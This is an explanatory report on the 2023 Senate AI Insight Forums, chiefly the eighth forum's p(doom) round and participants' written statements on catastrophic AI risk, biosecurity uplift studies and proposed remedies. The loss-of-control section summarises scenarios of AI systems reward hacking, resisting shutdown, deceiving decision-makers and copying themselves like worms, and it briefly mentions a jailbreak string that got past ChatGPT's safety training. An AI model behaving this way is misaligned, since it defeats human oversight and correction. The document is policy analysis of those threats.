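At the seventh forum, the actors' union wanted people to have a federal right to control copies of their voice and likeness. The film studios' representative told Miller that any such law must be narrow enough to protect free speech. Cynthia Rudin of Duke University said in an interview that government should forbid using models nobody can understand for high-stakes decisions, unless no understandable model can be as accurate.

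### The fifth forum: deceived voters

Schumer opened the forum on elections and democracy by saying, "This isn't theoretical." He cited a poll in which nearly six in ten adults worried that AI would spread false information in the 2024 campaign, and pointed to political advertisements that already used AI-generated images and voices. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), he stressed the deadline, because the 2024 national elections would be the first with such tools widely available. He also thought AI could help educate voters if guardrails came quickly.

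Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law gave the example of two activists who made 85,000 robocalls in 2020, mostly to Black Americans, falsely warning that voting by mail would expose them to the police and debt collectors. Hewitt told Miller that with AI, the activists could have chosen their targets more precisely and cloned the voice of somebody the voters trusted. Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute replied, also in an interview, that a person commits voter intimidation whatever the tool, and that existing laws already cover much of it. Hewitt's example partly supports her, since the courts held the two men to account, although a successful lawsuit after the election cannot restore anybody's lost vote.

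Participants also doubted the favorite technical remedy, labeling AI-generated content. Yaël Eisenstat of the Anti-Defamation League described fake images of the Israel-Gaza conflict that Adobe had sold, correctly labeled as AI-generated. She told Miller that the labels did not stop all the harm once people spread the images online. Senators already had bills on deceptive election content before them.

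### The ninth forum: losing to China

The last forum covered national security, and Schumer's main worry there was that the United States would move too slowly. His opening remarks were roughly 450 words long and, by Miller's count, mentioned China, its government or its investors eight times. He said that no discussion of AI and national security could ignore competition with the Chinese government. He put the first few questions to Schmidt. Unnamed sources told Miller that Schmidt and most of the industry participants responded by asking for more government money to speed up development.

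Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official, said in an interview that nobody had proposed adopting AI carelessly, and that the question was how to expand its use responsibly and "with speed". Matthew Biggs, president of a union of federal engineers, was less comfortable. He said he had reminded the companies asking for "big bets on AI" that they were talking about billions of taxpayers' dollars. He also wanted people involved in every security decision. In written statements, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center objected that AI safeguards for other agencies exempted much military and intelligence work.

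Six weeks earlier, Tegmark had disputed the idea of a race. He wrote that even a country that "won" the competition to build uncontrollable AI might lose its security or "possibly even our species". A senator who accepted Schumer's framing would want to move faster on advanced AI, while one who accepted Tegmark's would want to stop short of the most powerful systems.

### Which futures had a forum to themselves

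Innovation, work, elections, catastrophe and national security each had their own forum. The fourth forum covered banking, health care, hiring, housing and critical infrastructure, all in two hours. The sixth spent an hour each on privacy and liability, and the seventh covered transparency and copyright. No forum was devoted to discrimination, although participants raised it at several and Miller describes the fifth as largely about civil rights.

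The third forum spent less time on Korinek's scenario of a future without work than its title suggests. The hosts gave one hour to risks and one to opportunities, and the hour on risks also had to cover workplace surveillance and workers' loss of power. According to *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), both hours of the eighth forum were about catastrophe.

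## What did Schumer ask on 6 December 2023, and how did participants answer?

The Hill reported that Schumer's office scheduled the eighth forum for 10:30 a.m. to 12:30 p.m. His prepared opening and closing remarks and attendees' recollections give an outline of those two hours.

### The prepared opening

Schumer planned to start the hour on risks himself and then hand over to Young, while Rounds and Heinrich would lead the hour on solutions. He recalled the March letter asking for a six-month pause and spoke of widespread public concern. He said people wondered, for example, whether AI could make it easier to create "a deadly novel pathogen" or could surpass even the smartest humans. He wanted a discussion in "concrete and sober terms". He said the goal was to consider "what guardrails, if any" would prevent long-term harm, not to cause panic.

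He expected five subjects to come up:

- whether developers should let anyone download their models, including the weights (the numbers a model learns in training)
- the push to build AGI or superintelligent AI, so powerful that people would see it as a "digital god"
- how advanced AI systems will interact with one another as companies deploy more of them with less supervision
- what the next breakthrough after large language models might be, and how many more it would take to reach superintelligence
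- whether other countries would follow if the United States slowed the development of AGI

The phrase "digital god" must have displeased some people. Omaar (2023) had argued in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* that talk of "God-like AI" polarizes the subject and hinders good-faith work on the risks.

Schumer also asked for better analogies. He had often heard AI called the new fire or electricity, or equated with nuclear power or bioweapons, and he wanted participants to "avoid anything so clumsy as the usual fare". He thought AI was less innocuous than electricity and, in most of its uses, less dangerous than nuclear power.

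The comparisons mattered because each tends to suggest a policy. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng* likened AI to electricity and electric motors, and concluded that government should regulate products that use AI but not the underlying technology. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) pointed to nuclear power, aviation and medicines, where developers must show that something is safe before releasing it.

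### Thirty seconds each

Schumer's prepared opening speech does not contain the p(doom) question. He may have thought of it that morning or planned it as his first question after the speech.

Miller reported that Schumer opened the session by asking the seventeen participants to state their p(doom) and p(hope) for AGI in thirty seconds or less. Unnamed sources in the room also told Axios that he opened with p(doom). Axios defined p(doom) as the probability that AGI would be disastrous for humanity, and did not mention p(hope) or a time limit. Schumer confirmed to Axios that the topic had come up.

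Another participant, Andreessen Horowitz partner Martin Casado, mentioned the question in public three months later, when he interviewed Senator Young on stage at an event the firm held. In the transcript (Casado, 2024, *Why America Must Lead in AI Investment with Senator Todd Young*), he told Young that "when I was at the Insight forum, you asked me this question", and then asked Young for his p(doom). By "you", Casado probably meant the hosts in general, though Young may have repeated the question during his part of the session.

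Casado also promised Young "two questions that you asked me". The second was whether a catastrophe for humanity is more likely with or without AI. Casado said he was asking it with his own "flair", so it is poor evidence of the wording anyone used in December, though it may be a loose memory of p(hope).

The evidence that Schumer asked for p(doom) is therefore about as strong as it can be for a closed meeting. His exact words are less certain, and neither report shows whether he meant the overall chance of disaster or the chance if somebody builds AGI, or by what date.

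The meaning of p(hope) is even less clear. If it meant the chance of avoiding doom, it added no information, since a person with a p(doom) of 10% would have a p(hope) of 90%. If it meant the chance of a very good future, the same person might have given a p(hope) of 50%, leaving 40% for everything in between. Young told Casado that the hosts had tried to spend at least half of their time across the forums on the benefits of AI, which might explain why Schumer asked for a hopeful number too. No account gives anyone's p(hope).

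At thirty seconds each, the round would have taken eight and a half minutes. Each participant would have had time to give a number and a sentence or two about it, but hardly time for a definition.

### The answers that have names

Some participants told Miller that it was "surreal" and "mind boggling" to hear p(doom) come up in a Senate forum. An unnamed participant also used the word "surreal" when speaking to Axios, and said that some people declined to answer and the others' answers varied widely.

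Only three of the seventeen participants have a published answer attributed to them by name, and all three told Miller themselves how they had answered. The table also includes the two hosts whose answers are known, although neither seems to have answered during the forum.

| Person | Answer | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Malo Bourgon, Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Somewhere in the double digits | His interview with Miller |
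| Stuart Russell, University of California, Berkeley | Refused: doom is "not a probability, it's a decision problem" | His interview with Miller |
| Hodan Omaar, ITIF | No number; about the same as for other hypothetical, unproven risks | Her interview with Miller |
| Chuck Schumer, host | Declined to give one | Axios, the same day |
| Todd Young, host | "Low, but not non-existent" | His public conversation with Casado, posted in March 2024 |

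Bourgon said he doesn't think about the exact number very much. He found the probability unacceptably high whether it was a coin flip, two heads in a row or Russian roulette. He did not choose among these examples, which work out at 50%, 25% and about 17%.

Bourgon was more definite in writing. His *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023) called human extinction "the most likely outcome" of developing smarter-than-human AI before anyone has solved alignment. This is consistent with a lower overall figure, because people might solve alignment first or agree not to build such systems, and he was asking Congress to work toward that.

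Russell told Miller that "we're not just trying to predict the weather here", because people are deciding what will happen. His written statement also gave no probability, though he called further progress toward AGI, with current levels of safety and understanding, an "unacceptable risk" and listed human extinction among the possible results.

Omaar told Miller that her range for AGI was somewhere around her range for other risks that remain hypothetical. She suggested thinking about the chance of physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator, which met Schumer's request for a fresh analogy. In her written statement, she described how some people had feared that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would do this and destroy the Earth, which did not happen. She concluded that policymakers will have to deal with the potential risks of AGI anyway,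 because some experts warn about it, others dismiss the warnings, and policymakers cannot know which group is right. Her answer should therefore not be read as zero.

Young thought most doomsday scenarios were improbable but would be very harmful, and that governments should hedge against them. He told Casado that the first step was to study them much more closely before restricting anything. He expected some instability in the short run while people learned countermeasures, but thought AI could lower the overall risk in the long run. Casado replied that he agreed, which was the closest he came to giving his own answer.

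### The other fourteen

Only three of the seventeen answers appear to have been published with a name attached, and none of the three includes an exact figure.

The fourteen include Yoshua Bengio, probably the best-known scientist in the room, and the representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic. Okezue Bell of the advocacy group Fidutam spoke to Miller about the discussion, but Miller did not report a number from him. Titus (2023), in *Written statement of Alexander J. Titus*, stressed that he was giving his personal views rather than those of the institutions he worked with, so his answer, if it came out, would not represent his university's view.

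In a document written for the forum, Ng estimated a one in 10 million chance of AI "taking over" and causing human extinction within 100 years. He reached this figure by multiplying three guesses about what would have to go wrong. He called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable, but he believed the risk of this scenario was "vanishingly small". The figure excludes deliberate misuse, such as terrorists making a bioweapon. He may have answered differently when he had thirty seconds to respond.

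Bourgon's double-digit estimate is at least a million times Ng's, since the lowest double-digit percentage is 10%. Some of the gap could come from differences in what each man was estimating, because Bourgon did not tell Miller what he counted as doom or by when, but such differences can hardly explain all of it.

Ng wrote about the session again the following week in a newsletter, *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* (Ng, 2023). He described a "rousing dialogue" with the four hosts and repeated that misaligned AI seemed vanishingly unlikely to wipe out humanity by accident. He did not mention Schumer's request for a p(doom) or his own reply.

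### The two hours after the question

Attendees described a clear divide over the extent of the risks, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. Some were more convinced that AGI threatened humanity's existence, while others doubted anyone would build it soon.

Bell remembered the main dispute a little differently. He told Miller that many participants thought AGI was achievable, and very soon, but that they disagreed over whether it should be the main doomsday scenario to worry about. A lot of people argued that dealing with near-term problems would help prevent the long-term ones. Both accounts can be right, since several of the seventeen participants could have had doubts even if "many" did not.

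Miller listed nuclear weapons and bioweapons, deepfakes, competition with China, new regulatory bodies and thresholds for unacceptable risk among the subjects discussed. Bourgon wrote the same day that one of his central points was that the coming general AI systems are different, so the approach of the last fifty years won't work for them. After the forum, he told the Washington Examiner that there was "a general acknowledgment" of challenges that already need attention, including misinformation in the 2024 elections.

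Less is publicly known about the hour on solutions, and some attendees told Miller they would have liked more time for it. Bourgon thought that people need a deeper understanding of how these systems work to keep control of them. Russell criticized the skeptics, saying they were entitled to doubt the risk if they knew how to control AGI, but nobody claimed to know how, "and a lot of people were saying there is no risk".

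Russell's argument works against someone who accepts that AGI is coming but thinks it will be easy to control. It is weaker against someone who doubts that AGI is coming, because that person does not need a solution yet.

### Who said zero?

Russell also made the best-known claim about the answers. He told Miller that "a number of people said their p(doom) was zero" and that these were almost exactly the people with a financial interest, including those who work for AI companies or invest in them. He found it disappointing "how much people's interests dictate their beliefs".

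His account deserves considerable weight because he heard the answers himself. But he strongly disagreed with the people he was describing and did not say who they were or how many, and no other participant seems to have publicly confirmed the pattern. The written statements allow a partial check of his account.

Of the six participants with a commercial stake in AI, the two investors fit Russell's description fairly well. Ng's one in 10 million is so close to zero that a person with thirty seconds might just say "zero". Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, gave no probability but listed "AI Doomerism" among the greatest risks of the AI era, and wrote that people who predict the end of humanity often offer little or no data.

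The two people from the leading AI laboratories don't fit well with the idea that those with a stake in AI would answer zero. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic had as large a stake as anybody there. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Kaplan (2023) warned that future models might cause large-scale devastation, either through misuse or by acting against their designers' intentions. He allowed that making AI safe might be easy, but thought it crucial to prepare for less optimistic scenarios. It would be strange for him to write that and then answer zero. In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry*, Mądry (2023) also wrote of the "increasing risks" that AI systems may pose and of his team's work on catastrophic risk at OpenAI.

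If neither of them said zero, then at most four of the six people with a commercial stake did. Russell could still be right that the zeros came from people with money in AI, but that would not show that having money in AI leads people to say zero.

A small calculation shows how much the pattern would mean if he remembered it correctly. Suppose that three people said zero, and that a person's financial stake had nothing to do with it. The chance that all three would come from the group of six is

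6/17 × 5/16 × 4/15 ≈ 0.03

or about 3%. So coincidence would be a poor explanation, even with only three zeros. The number three is invented, though, and Russell said "almost".

Even a real pattern would not show that interests dictate beliefs, because people who already think AI is safe may be more willing to invest in it or build a company on it. The question was also vague, so someone who expected no AGI in the foreseeable future might honestly have said zero without believing that AGI would be harmless.

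The skeptics had their own theory about motives, and it points in the opposite direction. Ng accepted that some people who warn about AI are sincere, but he listed three groups with something to gain from fear:

- Large companies could use it to obtain licensing or reporting rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet.
- Nonprofits could raise money to fight "phantoms they conjured".
- Individuals could win visibility and speaking fees.

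Casado also thought that the established companies would exploit licensing at the expense of start-ups, a form of "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Ng added the more charitable explanation that people tend to overestimate the probability of a very unlikely disaster because they can picture it vividly.

According to Omaar, participants discussed whether alarm about AI came from real fear or from motives such as regulatory capture. Attendees told Miller that the group quickly dismissed the theory of ulterior motives. This evidently didn't persuade everyone, since Ng was still worried about lobbying and regulatory capture in his newsletter a week later.

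Together, the two theories could explain away almost any answer from OpenAI or Anthropic. Russell could have attributed an answer of zero from Kaplan to Anthropic's profits, and Ng could have attributed an answer of 30% to the company's wish for rules that keep competitors out. Bourgon's answer could also be attributed to self-interest, since his nonprofit exists to work on this danger and depends on people believing in it. Omaar's skepticism is harder to explain this way because she had no apparent stake in an AI company. Motives are a reason to check what people say, but they don't establish whether the number is right.

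### What the hosts took away

Schumer's closing statement, like his opening, does not mention p(doom). Schumer listed four points on which he thought "we can all agree":

1. AI is "the ultimate dual-use technology", with unimaginable potential if people manage it properly and both immediate and long-term risks if they don't.
2. Competition among open-source developers could help advance safety and security controls, but only if the leading companies take a "more modular and open approach".
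3. The country must create and enforce guardrails to prevent a race to the bottom by unscrupulous companies. These should cover short-term risks such as bias and misinformation as well as the long-term risks.
4. Research on alignment is key to reducing existential risk from AI, and the federal government should help make sure that it happens in the United States and happens quickly.

Schumer spoke of "what guardrails, if any" in his opening and of guardrails that "we must create and enforce" in his closing. The discussion may have prompted this change, but his staff may have drafted some of the closing beforehand, since its first point reuses a phrase from the prepared opening, "the ultimate dual-use technology".

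Not every participant can have agreed with all four points. Russell had written that freely available models dramatically increase the risks, because bad actors can use them and anyone can easily remove their safeguards. Ng and Casado had both defended open-source AI, so they would have welcomed the second point more than Russell. The fourth point presupposes that AI poses an existential risk, but Ng had written that he could see no plausible path from AI to human extinction. Each camp got something it wanted, which is perhaps how Schumer arrived at a list he could present as common ground.

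Schumer told reporters later that day that some participants were less alarmed about catastrophic risks than he had expected, according to Axios. He did not name them. The Washington Examiner reported that he said the panel had taken a calmer approach.

One possible reason is that even the worried participants feared later systems rather than the AI of 2023. Bourgon had written that present-day systems "do not pose an existential threat", and Kaplan that they were not an imminent concern. A senator expecting to hear about an emergency could easily have found this reassuring, although neither man meant it as a reason to wait.

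Young told reporters that it would be easy to call a risk either "doomsday level" or "not doomsday level", but that there were "many gradations in between". He hoped for a shared vocabulary and a way to measure the different levels. The round of thirty-second answers provided neither. When Casado asked Young for his own p(doom) three months later, his most precise answer was "low".

Rounds talked mostly about what would happen next. He said the hosts had "five or six" bills in mind but declined to name them, because committees would be less willing to take up bills the four senators had already claimed. European negotiators were about to finish the EU's AI Act, but Rounds was not concerned about falling behind them. He said EU regulation would drive AI development to the United States, and he did not want American rules to drive it on to the country's adversaries. Schumer said work on legislation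 had begun, but that he did not expect Congress to be able to legislate in every area.

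## What catastrophes did participants at the eighth forum describe?

In written statements of up to five pages, participants described quite different disasters. These included people losing control of an AI system and people using one they still controlled to make a pathogen or dominate everyone else. One pair of writers worried mainly that the United States would slow down and China would not.

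### How an AI system could get a harmful goal

Russell took his main example from the myth of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and whose food then turned to gold too. In the AI version, people give a system a fixed objective that leaves out something they care about, and the system pursues it anyway. Russell thought this had already happened on a small scale. He wrote that social media algorithms, which are designed to maximize clicks or engagement, had learned to manipulate people and polarize societies in the process.

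Those algorithms are very simple. A more intelligent system could recognize that people might interfere with its objective, so it could act first to stop them, acquire more resources and deceive them about its intentions. Russell compared the danger to losing at chess against a better program. The system wouldn't need to be conscious, which he thought films had wrongly taught people to fear. It wouldn't need a robot body either, since AI systems can already send email, buy things online and hire people to do physical work.

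Language models such as ChatGPT don't quite fit the Midas story, because developers train them to imitate human writing instead of giving them a fixed objective. Russell thought this was worse, because the models may have absorbed human goals, including persuading others, and nobody can tell which ones. He imagined hundreds of millions of people talking every day to chatbots whose answers happened to favor one side of an issue. Hostility toward China, for example, might gradually grow until a nuclear war became more likely "for no good reason". He gave no evidence that a chatbot had shifted opinion like this.

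Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, described three ways an AI system could end up with a harmful goal. In the simplest, a person instructs a powerful autonomous system to put its own survival first. Bengio wrote that some AI researchers have publicly said they want super-capable AIs to replace humanity, and he thought acting on such a wish should be a crime.

The second way is failed alignment. Developers want the system to have good goals and safety limits, but nobody knows how to instill them reliably. Bengio cited researchers who had found a string of characters that, typed before a request, got ChatGPT to answer questions it should have refused. This was good evidence that safety training was fragile in 2023, but weaker evidence about goals, because ChatGPT was doing what the user asked, which is closer to misuse.

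In the third, the system comes to value reward for its own sake. Developers can't write down human moral judgments as a formula, so they reward a model for behavior they like and penalize it for behavior they don't. They hope it will learn to behave well, but it might learn to pursue the reward instead. The surest way to get the reward is to take control from the people who give it. Bengio called this "reward hacking" and wrote that theoretical results show it happens once such a system is capable enough. He did not say how capable that is or how far the systems of 2023 were from it.

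The three stories then continue in the same way. A system can't achieve its goal if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from doing that. It could win people's trust, deceive decision-makers and form alliances with humans or other AIs. It could copy itself around the world as computer worms do, and plant weaknesses in the software behind banks, supply chains or autonomous weapons. It might also build a more advanced AI to help it.

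Bengio admitted that nobody can be fully confident about dangers that haven't been reproduced in a laboratory. He still thought catastrophe was "a distinct possibility, not a remote one", and wrote that all the academic work he knew on the subject supported that view. The lack of laboratory evidence matters most for the later steps. In 2023, researchers had examples of models breaking their safety rules, but none of a model spreading across the world to avoid a shutdown.

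### Handing over control a little at a time

Bengio also described how AI systems could eventually fill critical roles in society with little human oversight, without any of them rebelling. In this scenario, AI becomes faster and cheaper than people, so an organization lets it make more of the decisions, and competitors do the same to keep up. Checking the AI's decisions takes time and money, so people check fewer of them.

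This is hard to prevent because each step makes sense to the organization taking it. Being able to unplug a dangerous AI does not help much here because, as Bengio pointed out, the AI might bring so many short-term benefits that its developers would be unwilling to turn it off. He did not explain how weak oversight would lead to catastrophe. Presumably the systems would also need to have harmful goals or make mistakes too large for anyone to undo.

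### From human-level AI to extinction

Bourgon was more certain than Bengio. He wrote that loss of control "will result" if people build smarter-than-human AI with anything like their current understanding. His argument has roughly six steps:

1. A growing number of researchers think that AI could match people at most cognitive tasks within a decade, and possibly within a few years.
2. Progress won't stop there. Once scientists have automated a task such as chess, AI has generally overtaken people quickly and permanently.
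3. The tasks that AI will take over in this way include scientific research, persuasion and planning how to gain power.
4. Less intelligent beings have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. Over the last 10,000 years, people have caused a mass extinction of other species without hating them, because human goals conflicted with what those species needed.
5. To avoid the same fate, people would have to align AI with their own interests, and for that they would need at least a deep understanding of how it works. They don't have one. Developers "grow" these systems more than they build them, and anyone who looks inside sees only trillions of numbers.
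6. After more than a decade of research, nobody is near to solving alignment, and it could take generations. If smarter-than-human AI comes first, the most likely outcome is human extinction.

The second and fourth steps seem the most open to question. A chess program can practice against itself millions of times under fixed rules, while a scientist has to wait for experiments and a politician for voters. AI may surpass people in those fields too, but chess is a poor guide to how quickly. The comparison with other species supports loss of control better than extinction, since many species have survived alongside people. Bourgon did not describe how the extinction itself would happen.

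### Help with a biological weapon

Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande*, was concerned that a language model could help a person who wants to cause harm but doesn't know how. Making and using a biological weapon takes several kinds of knowledge, and even an experienced scientist has training in only some of them. A language model could supply the missing knowledge and help when an experiment goes wrong, so the person might succeed where they would otherwise have given up.

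Anthropic had asked Casagrande's company, Gryphon Scientific, to test whether Anthropic's models could help in this way. The team wrote several dozen questions about what an attacker would need to know, and asked each one at least ten times because a model can give different answers to the same question. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time.

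Gryphon also tested versions that simulated models from several months or a year earlier, and found them significantly worse. Casagrande thought this meant the remaining errors would soon disappear. He wrote that his team would probably have found little risk if it had done its study a year earlier, and might have found models that could "truly aid misuse" if it had done the study a year later.

Casagrande cited an experiment on the question that Zuckerberg's reply to Harris had raised, whether a model helps an attacker more than a search engine does. RAND, a research organization that had worked with his team, had several groups with similar experience plan a biological attack on paper, some with a language model and others with only the internet. He told the senators that the groups with a model planned the operational side significantly better but the scientific side no better. He called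 the finding preliminary because few groups had taken part.

The early finding that the senators had read did not hold up. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) reported the final result of what appears to be the same experiment in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. According to RAND's summary, they found that the language models of the time did not measurably change the risk of an attack. Casagrande had at least warned the senators that nobody had yet run a comparison large enough to settle the matter.

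Titus worried more about a pathogen unlike any in nature, which nobody would have prepared for. For an attack to succeed, AI would have to design a new genetic sequence, someone would have to turn it into physical DNA despite the supplier's checks, and the organism would have to work as intended. Titus therefore wanted researchers to measure how well AI can produce completely new sequences, and whether its designs get past suppliers' checks more easily than an expert's would. He also asked senators to regulate chatbots separately from specialized tools for biological design, because the risks differ.

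He repeatedly asked how much AI adds to the danger that already exists. He had put the question to many people testing models for dangerous biological knowledge, and as far as he knew, none of them had made the comparison.

Titus also described an opposite disaster, in which fear of AI leads to needless restrictions on biotechnology. People could die because a drug came too late or go hungry because food production stalled. Restrictions might also take away tools for responding quickly to a new disease. He called this a "doomsday scenario", but humanity would recover from it, as it would from most pandemics, so it would not count as doom in the strict sense of p(doom). Neither Titus nor Casagrande claimed that a biological attack would cause human extinction, so a person could share all their fears and still give a low p(doom).

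### The 2025 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of comparison that Casagrande and Titus had found missing. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through five practical tasks, modeled on the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

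Four people with language models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). Almost everyone in both groups failed, and a difference of one person is too small to show whether the models had an effect.

The models did seem to help a little. About 69% of the people who had them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, though the gap could be due to chance. The group with models also did better on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a language model made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean it lowered the chance of success, to 2.62 times. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source.

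The trial was too small to rule out a sizable effect. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to finish the core tasks. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers also warned against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced AI could do. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

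Language models help beginners much more with computer-based work than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with language models outperformed novices with only the internet, and even experts, on tasks relevant to biosecurity. Casagrande's 2023 questions also tested this kind of knowledge, and he reasonably expected that better models would soon know more. But the laboratory trial suggests that more knowledge was not enough for beginners there. The trial did not include trained scientists, whom Casagrande also thought the models could help.

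### AI that works, in the wrong hands

Bengio thought that even an aligned AI system could bring disaster if its owner wanted economic, political or military dominance. Democracies depend on nobody having too much power, and a company or government whose AI was far ahead of everyone else's might have too much. For example, it could use a system that was very good at persuasion to influence political opinion, even if the system was poor at science.

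This makes it hard to decide who should have access to the best models. Bengio opposed letting anyone download them, because terrorists could use them. Like Harris at the first forum, he pointed out how cheaply people could remove the protections on Meta's Llama 2. But if only one closed system is far ahead, a single leak, coup or loss of control could leave everybody else defenseless. He therefore proposed several publicly funded nonprofit laboratories in different democracies. They would share information, so that if one laboratory's system went wrong, the others could respond.

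Hannas and Chang (2023), in *Comments presented to the United States Senate AI Insight Forum*, feared that power would go to China. Hannas, Chang's colleague at Georgetown, did not take part in the forum. Both had earlier managed the collection of Chinese scientific publications for the CIA. In their scenario, the United States slows down for safety because it believes it has a comfortable lead. China catches up, builds AGI first and gives it the values of the Chinese Communist Party. They thought this was as dangerous to the United States, and arguably to all of humanity, as the usual AI safety problem.

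They gave four reasons to doubt the American lead. Chinese models were not far behind, and China might gain more from applying AI well than from having the best algorithms. China also had long experience of acquiring foreign technology, both legally and illegally. Finally, it was funding approaches to AGI that need less data than large language models, and few outsiders were watching this work.

Hannas and Chang complained that Americans could not tell how fast they needed to develop AI, because hardly anyone was following Chinese science closely. They estimated that the United States had fewer than 100 qualified analysts for this, compared with about 100,000 Chinese specialists who monitored foreign science. They did not ask the United States to race regardless of the risks. A national center that tracked Chinese AI through public sources would help senators whether they wanted to speed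 up or slow down.

The argument is weaker on why Chinese leadership would be a catastrophe rather than a serious defeat. It also assumes that whoever builds AGI first can decide its values, which Bourgon thought nobody yet knew how to do.

### The remedies

Most of the proposals in the statements follow from the disaster that their authors had in mind.

| Remedy | Who proposed it | Main danger | How it would work |
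|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of safety | Russell, Bengio | Loss of control, misuse | Developers must show regulators that a system is safe before they release it; Bengio wanted this before full training too |
| Licenses | Bourgon | Loss of control | A new federal office licenses development of the most advanced AI |
| Off-switch | Bengio, Russell | Developers who won't shut down a dangerous system | A regulator can turn the system off |
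| Chip registry | Bourgon | Development without oversight | The government records where advanced AI chips are, who owns them and what they are for |
| International coalition | Bourgon | A race between countries | Members build no smarter-than-human AI until there is a scientific consensus that it is safe |
| Better measurement | Titus, Casagrande | Biological misuse | Researchers test how much AI adds to what people can already do |
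| Monitoring center | Hannas and Chang | Chinese leadership in AI | Analysts follow Chinese progress through public sources |

Bengio compared proof of safety to the approval of a new drug, where the manufacturer has to produce the evidence. If the government had to find the faults itself, companies would have less reason to invest in safety research. Russell accepted that nobody can say exactly what a "safe" AI system is, and suggested starting with a few "red lines". Any system that copied itself, broke into other computers, revealed classified information that matters to national security or defamed real people would have to come off the market immediately.

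Defamation is a much smaller harm than human extinction, but a regulator can check for it, and a developer who can't stop a model from falsely accusing real people of crimes will struggle to promise anything about more serious behavior. Russell wrote that meeting these requirements would force developers to learn how to control what they build, though it would not make a system harmless. Taken literally, the rule could have removed the main chatbots of 2023 from sale, because he listed the defamation of real people among the things that existing language models were already doing.

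A regulator's off-switch works against a careless or unscrupulous company, but does much less against an AI system that has already copied itself to other computers, the outcome Bengio feared. He also wanted specific controls to detect self-replication, and described the switch as one of several layers of defense. Russell wanted every copy of a publicly downloadable model to register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down. He did not explain what would stop users from deleting that code, although he had warned that they can easily remove the safeguards from such models.

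Bourgon focused on chips because computing power is the main ingredient of advanced AI that is hard to get. In the short term, he wanted companies to test their models for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the new AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department, which could stop development in a national security emergency. He hoped countries would eventually move the most advanced chips into a few monitored data centers, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Export controls would keep these chips from countries that stayed outside the coalition.

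Bourgon admitted that this would probably take unprecedented international cooperation. It also depends on advanced AI continuing to need huge numbers of chips. If Hannas and Chang were right about China's search for other routes to AGI, a coalition that only counted chips might miss a Chinese project that needed few of them.

### What the companies promised

Kaplan and Mądry described their own companies' policies to the senators. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels and required stricter precautions for models with greater potential for catastrophe. The levels were loosely modeled on the government's rules for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Kaplan wrote that the system "implicitly requires" Anthropic to pause training temporarily if its models improve faster than its safety measures. He hoped that other companies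 would adopt the same standard, so that they would compete to solve safety problems, and that governments might later base regulation on it.

Mądry had less detail to offer because OpenAI was still writing its Preparedness Framework. He named four kinds of catastrophic risk his team would track: persuasion tailored to individuals; cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and models that act autonomously. The team would also look for dangers that nobody had thought of. He promised thresholds that would trigger changes in security, development and deployment, but did not specify the thresholds. Unlike Bengio or Bourgon, he did not explain how any of these risks would lead to disaster.

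Mądry also defended "iterative deployment", releasing gradually stronger systems and learning from the problems that appear. Russell wanted proof of safety before release. Learning from experience works well when the first serious failure is small enough to recover from, and the worried participants doubted that it would be that small.

Bourgon did not expect voluntary policies to be enough. He mentioned Anthropic's and wrote that companies had an almost insurmountable financial incentive to keep building more capable models, even if the risks were severe.

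Anthropic's commitment to pause lasted until 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the original version of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a commitment to stop development and deployment if the company could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which it called "a comprehensive rewrite" (Anthropic 2026).

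Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. It now separates the precautions it plans to take whatever its competitors do from a stricter set it recommends for the whole industry, and it will not commit to following the stricter set unilaterally. It remains free to pause, as it made clear in April, but this is much less than Kaplan had described to the senators.

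In the blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. The person who led the rewrite of the policy defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause on its own. Bourgon's warning about voluntary policies seems to have held up fairly well, although Anthropic blamed competition rather than money.

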